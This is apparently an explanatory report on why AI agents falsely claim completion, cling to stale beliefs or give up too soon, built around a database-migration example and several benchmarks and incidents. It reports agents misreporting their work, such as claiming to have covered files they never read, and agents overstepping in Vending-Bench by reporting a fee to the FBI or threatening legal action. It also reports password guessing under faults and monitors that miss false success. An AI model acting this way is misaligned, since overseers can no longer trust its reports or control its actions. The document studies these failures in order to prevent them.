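*BABA-Bench* (October 2026), which has agents pursue long cases on behalf of patients, found the same problem. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called the "finish" tool with required work still open, and 219 because it ran out of actions. In nearly all of those 744 runs, the agent had done some of the work. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 88% of its completion claims correct.

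In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026), a test of long command-line tasks, most failures were timeouts, but agents ended 124 runs themselves. In some of those runs, the agent had done most of the task and stopped with a good deal of time left.

### Why model judges miss false success

Developers often have a second model read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on τ²-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would score 0.5.

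Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It achieved 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

The judges mostly responded to confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the closing message used phrases like "successfully" or "has been processed", regardless of what had happened. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and there the judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success. Explicitly reminding the judges that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 with the same reminder, which is worse than guessing.

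A simple statistical classifier did much better. It scored 0.83 on τ²-bench, using the words in each run, and 0.95 on AppWorld, using the sequence of requests. If people could review only 10% of τ²-bench runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also has to learn the vocabulary of each setting. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

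The classifier recognizes the style of runs that tend to end badly, so it could miss a bad run by an agent with a different style. It doesn't verify anything either. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system.

### Claims made without another look

The strongest agents of late 2026 have the same weakness when they control robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. The agent had to decide when it was done, because reaching the goal did not end an episode. A separate scorer checked the physical result.

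| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another observation | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims where the last images showed the failure | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The last two rows come from an analysis of 23 of the tasks. For the final row, a model with a fresh context looked only at the last images the agent had already received. With Codex, this judge was the same model that had made the false claim. The agents usually had enough evidence to recognize the failure, but they either overlooked that evidence or didn't consult it.

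In one trial on a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes in a row without checking the gaps between them. The gaps were wrong, but it declared the task complete.

Checking each action did not solve this. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement.

| | Success | Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 73.3% | 87.5% |
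| Agent receives the result of each check | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Failed actions are also retried automatically | 66.7% | 75.0% |

Each row of the table covers 60 episodes, but the last column compares only 14 of 16 failures with 13 of 16 and 15 of 20, too few to establish a real improvement. Only 2 of the 32 automatic corrections fixed a failed grasp. Even perfect checks on actions would miss some failures, because a row of dominoes can be wrong even when every domino is standing.

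These results seem to conflict with Advani's, in which model judges did little better than guessing. The robot judge was a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. It also had a picture of the result, while Advani's judges had only a record of what the agent had done and been told. For the migration, this suggests giving a reviewer the fresh list of connections to the old database, without the agent's account of its work.

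### Reaching the goal without stopping

Agents also make the opposite mistake. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGIL, a test of 20 models on 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes. The agent sees one image per step from its own viewpoint and gets no message about whether an action worked. It must end with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open".

VIGIL gives each episode two scores. W is 1 if the required condition holds at the end. B is 1 only if the agent also ends with a report that matches the world. Averaged over all episodes, W − B is the share of episodes in which the condition held but the agent didn't correctly report it.

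| Model | W | B | W − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but in 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL had met the condition, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around. Gemini did this in only 4 episodes.

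A model with a small gap can still be unreliable in its reports. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes. Its gap is small partly because it reached few goals, which left few that it could fail to report. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of episodes.

Helping the agents act did not always help them judge the result. When Chen and colleagues told the agents whether their path was blocked or an object was out of reach, Gemini's B rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its B rose by less than one point because it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

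An agent that keeps acting after it has finished wastes time and may undo its own work. The agents in VIGIL received a new image at every step, so observing is not enough. The agent also has to compare what it sees with the condition it wrote down, and stop if they match.

### Deliveries that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) reports a costly case of agents treating an expected delivery as one that had already happened. The agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to several months. When an agent ordered stock, it received an email with an expected arrival date, then a second email once the goods had arrived.

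Agents often assumed that the goods had arrived as soon as the expected date came, but the delivery could come later that day. When an agent sent a helper to fill the machine in the morning, the helper found nothing in storage. Several agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong, when waiting for the second email or checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, decided to close the business. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.
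- o3-mini, in its worst run, looked for somebody to resolve the issue and later stopped calling its tools correctly for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, believing it had almost no money left when it still had about half of its starting balance.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived. It never looked again, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action for not delivering.

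Haiku's belief was stale in the strict sense, because the storage was empty when it looked and the delivery then made the belief false. The other three began with an unchecked prediction.

Gemini 2.0 Flash made a similar mistake but recovered. Hundreds of messages after declaring the business a failure, it reread an old email, noticed that the date was later than its attempt to fill the machine, and began selling again.

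These collapses were occasional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, and in its best run it tracked stock and sales carefully throughout. The collapses did not coincide with the agents' memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

All these models are long out of date. In *AutoVend* (2026), an October test that also involves delivery delays, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule for reordering stock. But that result alone doesn't show that they made the same mistake.

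### How much of this is staleness

Most of the false reports of success in these studies come from agents that never checked whether they had met the goal, or that ignored what they saw. Outdated evidence seems to account for few of them, although no study measured its share directly.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that agents claim to have done checks they never did. In September 2026, they asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. All the files fitted within each model's context, and the task did not depend on anything changing. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

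Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 review runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8%, the agent claimed to have covered every file, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. These claims were false from the start rather than outdated.

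VIGIL gives a rough upper limit on the share of false success reports that stale beliefs could explain in household tasks. Across its ten main models, the agent had made no progress in 65% to 88% of false reports, so at most 12% to 35% could involve a condition that had once been partly or wholly true. Most of these remaining reports followed incomplete navigation or a failed attempt to use an object, so the stale share is probably much lower. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the agents believed their reports or made them only to end the episode.

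The robot results are harder to separate into stale beliefs and other errors, because an object can slip after the agent has seen it in the right place. But in 70% to 81% of false claims, the agent's last images already showed the failure, so the latest evidence was usually recent enough.

We can learn little from these tests about jobs like the migration, because almost nobody in them changes the agent's finished work. At the rollback rate assumed earlier, more than a third of the services the agent correctly tested on day one would be back on the old database by day three. An agent could check every service perfectly as it went and still make a false report, unless it checked them all again at the end.

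### When a later session declares the project finished

A long job often runs through several sessions, each with a fresh context, and an agent starting a new session can mistake partial progress for a finished project. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this in an experiment where Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. After some features had been built in earlier sessions, the agent in a later session would see the progress and declare the job done.

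That session could observe the project's current state, so its evidence was fresh, but it lacked a full statement of the goal to compare with that state. Anthropic therefore had the first session expand the request into a file of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and mark them all as failing. Later sessions were allowed to change only the field that records whether a feature passes. Anthropic similarly advises users to have Claude write tests before it starts work and track them in a structured file.

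Starting with "failing" is useful because the agent then treats missing evidence as unfinished work. The migration agent could likewise start by marking twelve services "not shown to be on the new database". But a passing mark can become stale, for example if a change to the login page in session 9 breaks a chat feature that passed in session 3. Each mark therefore needs a date and a code version, like any other entry in memory, and the agent should rerun every test in the last session.

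### Making the check a condition for stopping

An agent that plans to check its work can still skip the check. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that the agent stops when the work looks done, and describes several ways to require a check first. A user can ask for one in the prompt, or set a goal condition that a separate evaluator tests after every turn. A stricter option is a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish and blocks it from finishing until the check passes.

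Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row. This prevents an endless loop, but it also lets an agent stop while its check is still failing. The harness should record such a run as unfinished.

A script also has to check the right source. If it read the migration agent's progress file, it would find "service 4 migrated" and let the agent stop, so it should query the old database instead.

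When a goal is too complex for a script to check, a second agent can test the result. In a later experiment, Anthropic had a second agent click through each application as a user would. Before the first agent wrote any code for a feature, the two agreed on what "done" would mean. One part of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The complete system, which also included a planner, produced a playable game, while a single agent produced a game that looked finished but did not respond to the controls. This was a single comparison, and the complete system cost over 20 times as much.

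The second agent was not a good tester at first. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic had to revise the agent's instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, the tester became unnecessary for tasks that the first agent could do reliably, but it still caught gaps in harder ones, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off without recording anything.

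A reviewer can be too strict as well. Anthropic's documentation notes that a model asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and recommends limiting it to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. In the migration, the handover should wait if the reviewer finds billing connected to the old database, but not if it only objects to a table's name.

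## Checking before giving a goal up as impossible

The registry's refusal at 16:32 on day one did not show that uploads would keep failing until the end of day three. The evidence needed to show that a goal is impossible depends on why it seems out of reach.

### Four grounds for "impossible"

An agent may judge a goal impossible because it has a proof that the goal can't be reached, because a rule forbids an action it needs, or because something is broken. The fault may last until somebody repairs it, or it may clear up on its own.

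| Ground | Example from the migration | Evidence the agent needs | When the belief should expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Copying 40 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes over four days, and the agent has three | The figures and the calculation | When one of the figures changes |
| Standing rule | The company forbids database changes during month-end accounting | The current text of the rule, whom it covers and who can waive it | On the rule's end date, or when its owner withdraws it |
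| Lasting fault | The agent's account has lost its permission to upload | An error that identifies the cause, and a failed attempt at any repair the agent may make | When somebody with the right access repairs it |
| Temporary fault | The registry is overloaded | One failed call | Within minutes or hours, depending on how long such faults usually last |

A proof that a goal is impossible holds only while its premises are true, so trying again is pointless until one of them changes. For example, if a colleague decides that half of the data can stay in an archive, the copy takes a little over two days and the goal is possible again.

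An agent shouldn't test whether a rule still applies by breaking it. A successful upload doesn't show that a freeze on changes has ended. The agent has to read the current rule or ask the rule's owner. Nakayashiki's agents often skipped this step when they obeyed withdrawn warnings.

Lasting and temporary faults are hard to tell apart because both can begin with the same error message. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, wrote explicit rules for separating them. Their test, ImpasseBench, gives coding agents solvable repair tasks and then breaks the environment in one of twelve ways. For each lasting fault, the researchers define when an agent has seen enough to know that it needs outside help:

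- If the file system is read-only, the error message is enough.
- If a software package is missing, the agent also needs a failed attempt to install it.
- If the agent loses its sandbox (the isolated machine where it runs commands), it needs three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two.

These thresholds suit the experiment and are not general limits on retrying. A specific error message can also give the wrong cause, as when Amazon's EC2 cloud service reported a capacity shortage that did not exist.

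### How a timeout becomes a rule

A memory can turn a temporary fault into something that looks permanent. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent whose calls to a service repeatedly time out. Its memory may go through three versions:

1. "The call timed out."
2. "The service is down."
3. "Avoid this service."

The timeout is an observation, and a record of it stays true if it includes the date. "The service is down" adds a cause and leaves out the time. The service might have been working all along but limiting how many requests the agent could make. Still, "the service is down" is a claim about the world that a single successful call would refute.

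"Avoid this service" is an instruction, so no observation can show that it is false. An agent that obeys it stops calling the service, so it never sees a call succeed. A truth maintenance system could withdraw the instruction along with the belief behind it, but only if someone had stored the link between them.

Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error. Letting the agent overwrite its conclusion does not solve the problem, because a successful call would change the memory to "the service works" and the next brief fault would change it back.

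### Keeping more than one explanation

Their own system, BeliefMem, published in May 2026, stores several explanations for the same observations, each with its own probability. When the agent searches its memory, it sees these explanations together. For the registry, it might read that a permanent failure has a probability of 0.6 and a rate limit has a probability of 0.5. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, because BeliefMem updates each explanation separately.

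When a new observation supports an explanation, its probability p becomes

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. This is known as a noisy-OR rule. It multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − p, by 1 − Δ each time. Suppose the agent believes in a permanent failure with probability 0.6, and two more calls time out, each with strength 0.5:

- after the first timeout, 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
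- after the second, 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

(BeliefMem actually starts new entries between 0.7 and 0.9, so its belief would rise even higher.) If an upload then succeeded, that would be evidence for a rival explanation, and BeliefMem would cut the probability of permanent failure to 0.25.

The rule treats each timeout as separate evidence, but timeouts within one outage are not independent. A service that is down for an hour will refuse a call at 16:33 and another at 16:34 for the same reason. Suppose the fault is either permanent, with probability 0.6, or an outage that lasts an hour on average, and that every call fails until the fault ends. If a call still fails t hours after the first one, and the registry has not recovered and failed again in between, the probability of a permanent fault is

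0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−t))

| Time of the latest timeout | Probability that the fault is permanent |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes after the first | 0.61 |
| 1 hour after | 0.80 |
| 3 hours after | 0.97 |

Two quick retries should therefore barely change the agent's belief, although the noisy-OR rule would raise it to 0.9. One retry three hours later is much stronger evidence. A builder could allow for this by making Δ depend on the time since the previous failure. In BeliefMem, a language model chooses Δ when it reads the observation, and Liao and colleagues don't treat the result as a calibrated probability.

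BeliefMem also handles age in a way that could mislead an agent. It ranks entries for retrieval by

similarity × λ^τ

where τ is the number of time steps since the entry last changed and λ is at most 1. An old entry moves down the list, but its probability stays the same. If the registry entry is still among the top results on day three, the agent will read "permanent failure, 0.9", although the recovery-rate formula gives an ordinary outage almost no chance of lasting that long.

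### What the BeliefMem experiments show

Liao and colleagues tested the system on 274 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, using Qwen3-Next-80B. The lower rows of the table show the results after they removed parts of BeliefMem.

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| ReadAgent, the best of the other systems | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem, built from 3,000 example runs | 58.7% |
| BeliefMem, built from 1,500 example runs | 59.9% |
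| Keeping only the likeliest explanation | 28.7% |
| Keeping all explanations but hiding their probabilities | 51.8% |
| Never updating existing entries | 40.8% |
| Never adding entries | 22.6% |

Most of the gain over keeping a single explanation came from keeping the alternative explanations, and showing their probabilities added about eight points. But the single-explanation version scored lower than Mem0, which got 39.8%, so it may not be representative of a well-designed memory that keeps one explanation.

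The researchers built BeliefMem's memory from expert demonstrations before the test began, and nothing in the simulation broke down and recovered. These results therefore don't show how BeliefMem would handle an outage.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to this case, Liao and colleagues planted 102 false conclusions in the memory and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the conclusions as a memory that kept only one, and needed 4.75 updates on average. However, the researchers supplied the correcting evidence, which an agent that is avoiding the registry would have to get for itself.

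### A procedure for retrying

The harness can make sure that the agent does so. For a fault that might be temporary, it can follow five steps.

1. **Check whether the call worked.** A timeout means only that no answer arrived. The registry may have accepted the package, so the agent should look for it before uploading it again.
2. **Retry with increasing delays.** If the delays are 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and so on, the agent retries 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes after the first failure.
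3. **Pause, then send one trial request.** The agent works on something else in the meantime.
4. **Look for another route.** It should use only routes that it has permission to use.
5. **Write a dated report.** This should list what the agent tried and state what would have to change before it could continue.

Doubling the delay after each failed attempt keeps the number of attempts small. In 42 hours, the agent would retry 11 times, compared with 2,520 times if it retried every minute. It would notice the recovery from an outage of T minutes no later than 2T + 1 minutes after the first failure. That is too slow for long outages, since the gap between the tenth and eleventh attempts is 17 hours. The harness should therefore also cap the delay at, say, two hours.

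The trial request comes from the circuit breaker, a standard component that stops one program from overloading another that is failing. Normally the breaker is "closed" and lets calls through. After too many failures it "opens" and rejects calls without sending them. After a pause it becomes "half-open" and lets a few trial calls through. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of successes in a row closes it again, and any failed trial reopens it. An agent with the note "avoid this service" also stops calling the service, but nothing prompts it to try again after a pause.

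The usual settings don't suit an agent. Microsoft (2025) lists a configuration in which the breaker can open only after at least 100 calls within 30 seconds, and then pauses for 5 seconds. The migration agent may upload one package an hour, so its breaker needs a threshold of a few failures and a pause of minutes or hours.

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns against letting repeated failures prolong a pause in calls. The first failure should determine when the pause ends. An agent can easily make a similar mistake by copying "registry refuses uploads" into each new summary and updating the note's date each time. A rule to recheck the note after 24 hours would then never apply. The harness should keep the time of the last real refusal, however often the agent rewrites the note.

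The trial also has to test the action that failed. If the agent opens the registry's home page, it learns only that the server is running, not that it accepts uploads.

Sometimes only an unusual route works. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on a square in *Pokémon Blue* because its controls were too slow for it to walk off. Two of the game's usual means of escape also failed. After four hours, the agent thought of flying to another town, and that worked.

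### The registry note, rewritten

After the 16:32 refusal on day one, the agent would retry at 16:33, 16:35, 16:39 and 16:47. It would then start on a service that needs no upload, and try the upload again at 17:03 and 17:35. If the registry recovered at 17:20, the 17:35 attempt would publish the package, and the agent would never have to write "registry refuses uploads".

If the attempt at 18:39 failed too, the agent should tell somebody. Only about one outage in eight would last that long if the average is an hour. Its report might look like this:

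| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Blocked | Publishing the package for service 7 |
| Evidence | "Temporarily unavailable", first received at 16:32 on day one |
| Tried | Seven more uploads, the latest at 18:39, with the same result; no other permitted route |
| Cause | Unknown; downloads still work |
| Progress | Package built and tested, not published |
| Help needed | The registry's owner should check the upload service |
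| Next trial | 20:39, then every two hours |
| Continue when | An upload from the agent's account succeeds |

Agents asking for help often leave out some of what they have already done. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a model grade 3,149 help requests written by agents. Nearly all included the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or verified.

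### Whether agents give up too soon

Within a single session, agents seem to retry far more often than they quit. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. Every task could still be solved by retrying, using another tool or checking a suspicious result. After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases and stopped in under 12%.

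Frequent retries did not make a model more successful, and even the best model solved only 51.3% of the tasks. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering. Another 26.7% ended early or with an invalid answer, so giving up too soon was a less common problem.

A better diagnosis helped most agents more than extra time did. On a sample of 200 tasks, a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised the success rates of five models by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Ten more rounds without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

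ImpasseBench lets agents give up by calling a tool that ends the run and asks a person for help. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, had this tool in 816 runs in which the sandbox failed twice and then recovered. Agents asked for help in only 10 of those runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the agent stopped before changing any code and so failed a task it might have solved.

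The opposite mistake was much more common. When the fault was lasting, agents without the help tool had enough evidence after about 7.5 steps on average but kept working.

| After the agent had enough evidence of a lasting fault | Without the help tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that hit a limit, nearly always the 80 allowed steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
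| Runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password | 3.89% | 0.68% |

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks the agent should retry, tasks where it should switch to another tool, and tasks it cannot complete. It also gives the agent an estimated chance of recovery for each combination of tool and error. For example, if the agent began by treating all recovery rates as equally likely, and 8 of 10 tasks in which the registry timed out later recovered, the estimate would be (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. The estimate for "permission denied" would be separate and probably much lower.

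With these odds, a list of alternative tools and some rules for recovery, Qwen3 4B completed 36.9% of tasks with faulty tools, up from 20.1%. The odds improved during the test because the benchmark revealed whether each task had succeeded, which an agent in real use often doesn't learn. The evaluation also left out the impossible tasks, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues chose not to reward stopping during training because that might teach agents to quit early. Their results therefore don't show whether the agents can recognize an impossible task.

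None of these tests measures the mistake in the migration example, where an agent reads about a failure in an old note instead of seeing it happen. A model that readily retries after an error may still skip the same action because a two-day-old note rules it out.

### Remembering a failure without understanding it

A record of failed attempts doesn't help much if it gives the wrong cause for the failures. In *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents play puzzle games through screenshots and mouse actions. In one game, the player removes boards by moving their screws into a few free holes. If the holes fill up before another board comes loose, the level becomes unsolvable, but the game displays no notice of this.

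The researchers placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such dead ends. Without help, it restarted the level in only 8. In two thirds of the runs, it decided that its click had missed the screw and tried again, treating an impossible position as a temporary fault. When the researchers told it that the board needed recovery, it restarted in 23 of the 24.

Restarting made the level solvable again, so the agent was right to keep the goal but should have restarted instead of continuing from that position. The researchers then compared clearing the failed attempt from memory, keeping it in full, and replacing it with the agent's own summary. Three GPT-5.6 models made 126 retries in total, and none completed the level. In the main comparison, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents without it.

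The summaries suggest why. All 24 listed a failed click or missing information as the cause of failure, and none mentioned that the holes had run out. Fifteen included instructions to continue the failed plan on the next attempt.

Repeating an action makes sense after a temporary fault, when the world may have changed since the last attempt. If nothing has changed, the agent has to do something different. Its report on the registry should therefore give the likely cause of the failure or state that the cause is unknown.

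### When software enforces a mistaken block

Some harnesses don't leave the decision to the agent. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a program that marks each step of a project as "to do", "blocked" (an earlier step is unfinished), "done" or "cancelled". In its strictest form, the program rejects any action that conflicts with its record.

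A program that keeps a record and tells the model what to do works very well when the record is right. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 235B handled 38% of ten-step projects without a mistake from the conversation alone, 84% when the program told it what to do, and 98% when the program also enforced its record.

The researchers then corrupted the record by changing which steps were done and deleting links between steps. The share of flawless projects dropped from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, 41% with 1.9, and 6% with 6.5.

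Mistakes also occurred without deliberate corruption, because a language model had built the record from the user's instructions. In the main runs with enforcement, Qwen3 235B missed 68 steps it should have carried out. In 35 of these, the program had wrongly marked the step as blocked, and the agent could not override the mark.

Refusals can also lead to false success. With the smaller Qwen3.6 35B, 70 of 86 refused actions came with a reply that read as though the agent had done the work. When the program reported each refusal immediately, this no longer happened.

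If a harness turned the day-one note into a ban on uploads, it would block the one action that could show the registry had recovered. A block imposed because of a fault should therefore let trial requests through, like a half-open circuit breaker. If the block enforces a rule instead, it should allow no trials and expire when the rule does.

### False notes that keep an agent trying

False notes can also make an agent pursue a goal it cannot reach. *Gemini 2.5* describes this in the Pokémon runs and calls it context poisoning. False statements about the game got into the agent's goals and summaries, where they could take a long time to remove, and the agent became fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals.

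The design of the harness helps explain why such statements lasted. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the detailed history, and every 1,000 turns the harness compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals, so a false statement could survive in one place after the agent had corrected it in another, and the observation that would have exposed it might already be gone.

Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's work and looked for false beliefs. But it read the same context as the agent, including the false notes. The map was more reliable because the harness filled it in from the game's own data as the agent explored.

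Retrying would not have helped here, because the agent was already trying too hard. It needed to check what evidence it had that the goal was possible and look for a record of that evidence outside its own summaries.

### The cost of retrying when a goal really is impossible

Retrying an impossible goal wastes effort, and ImpasseBench shows that the waste can be large. Retrying can also be dangerous. Every unsafe request that Chen, Zhao and colleagues detected under a lasting fault came after the agent had enough evidence to know that it needed help.

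Those agents were working continuously, whereas retrying with growing delays takes little time. With delays that double up to a cap of two hours, the migration agent would make 26 more attempts in 42 hours. At a minute each, the attempts would take 26 minutes. With 240 minutes of work at stake, they are worthwhile if the chance that the registry will accept uploads again in those 42 hours is at least 11%. If the real cause is a withdrawn permission that takes 100 hours on average to restore, the chance is still 34%. The 40-terabyte copy has no chance of succeeding until somebody changes the figures, so the agent should not retry it before then.

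An agent can also finish more work by asking for help than by persisting. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B a monitor that alerted it when its errors together indicated a lasting fault. The agent then asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%, and its success after the fault was repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on tasks without faults hardly changed. The harness repaired the fault as soon as it accepted the request. A colleague might take until the next morning, and may not tell the agent when the repair is done, so the agent should keep sending trial requests while it waits.

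## Keeping a check valid until the action is taken

Suppose the migration agent fixes the problem that kept invoices from loading and moves service 4 to the new database again. At 17:00 on day three, it queries the old database and finds no programs connected to it. The agent then spends 30 seconds writing a command to delete the old invoice tables, and runs it. If a colleague puts billing back on the old configuration during those 30 seconds, the agent deletes tables that service 4 is using.

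The time between confirming a condition and acting on it is called the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. It often lasts only milliseconds in ordinary programs, but it can last seconds or minutes in a language-model agent because the model has to read the result of the check and decide what to do.

### Why another check does not close the gap

The earlier formula for rollbacks also applies to this gap. For twelve services that each roll back at a rate of 1% an hour, it gives these chances.

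| Gap before the deletion | Chance that a service moves back during it |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes (the agent reruns all the tests first) | 3.9% |
| 30 seconds (the model writes the command) | 0.1% |
| 0.1 seconds (a script checks, then deletes) | 0.0003% |

Only the last check before the deletion counts, so checking every minute all afternoon gives no extra protection. A later check shortens the gap between checking and deleting but can't remove it, because the agent has to finish checking before it starts deleting.

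Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500, but the price rose to $700 after the agent decided to buy and before it clicked. All ten agents failed. A warning in the prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference to the one agent that received it.

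The researchers then had the browser record changes to the page while that agent was thinking, and cancel the action if it found any. This prevented the error in all 14 test cases and cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13. Some gap remains because browsers have no way to check a page and click on it in a single step. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also cancel an action.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, and a late check protects far less when they don't. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, on a database that another program was changing. With random timing, a check just before the write kept unsafe writes to 0.2% or less, compared with 66.0% in one busy set-up without a check. But when the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and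 the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without the check, which was every trial with a harmful change.

An attacker may deliberately time a change to fall between the check and the action. A change can also happen then by accident, if whatever delays the action also makes a conflicting change more likely.

### How an old plan emptied a DNS record

On October 19, 2025, a check that had gone out of date made DynamoDB, an AWS database service, unreachable in Northern Virginia. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates a name into server addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the DNS entry for DynamoDB's main regional name became empty.

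1. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans that list which servers each name should point to. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans.
2. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan already in place.
3. That Enactor then met unusually long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
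4. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every name. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was now out of date, so nothing stopped it.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. The regional name depended on that plan, so all of its addresses disappeared.

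The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. New connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m.

Each Enactor already made its updates through transactions, which kept two plans from getting mixed up under one name, but it compared the plans' ages outside the transaction. An Enactor also has to retry when another one is updating the same name, so a conflict can lengthen the gap between the comparison and the update, during which the comparison can become outdated. The clean-up had a related weakness because it checked how old a plan was but not whether anything was using it.

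### Working servers that EC2 could not use

The same outage later made an achievable goal look impossible. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, could not start new ones although the physical servers were still there.

A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server. A lease is a temporary right that ends unless the holder renews it, so the program has to check in with every server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB and began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Over the next two and a half hours the leases ran out, but virtual machines that were already running carried on as normal.

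DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 a.m., but many servers still had no lease. EC2 does not place new machines on servers without a lease, so requests failed with the error "insufficient capacity". An agent that took the error literally might have noted that the region had run out of machines.

So many leases needed restoring that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the management system. Every server had a lease by 5:28 a.m. Some launches then succeeded, but others now failed with "request limit exceeded" because the limits were still in place.

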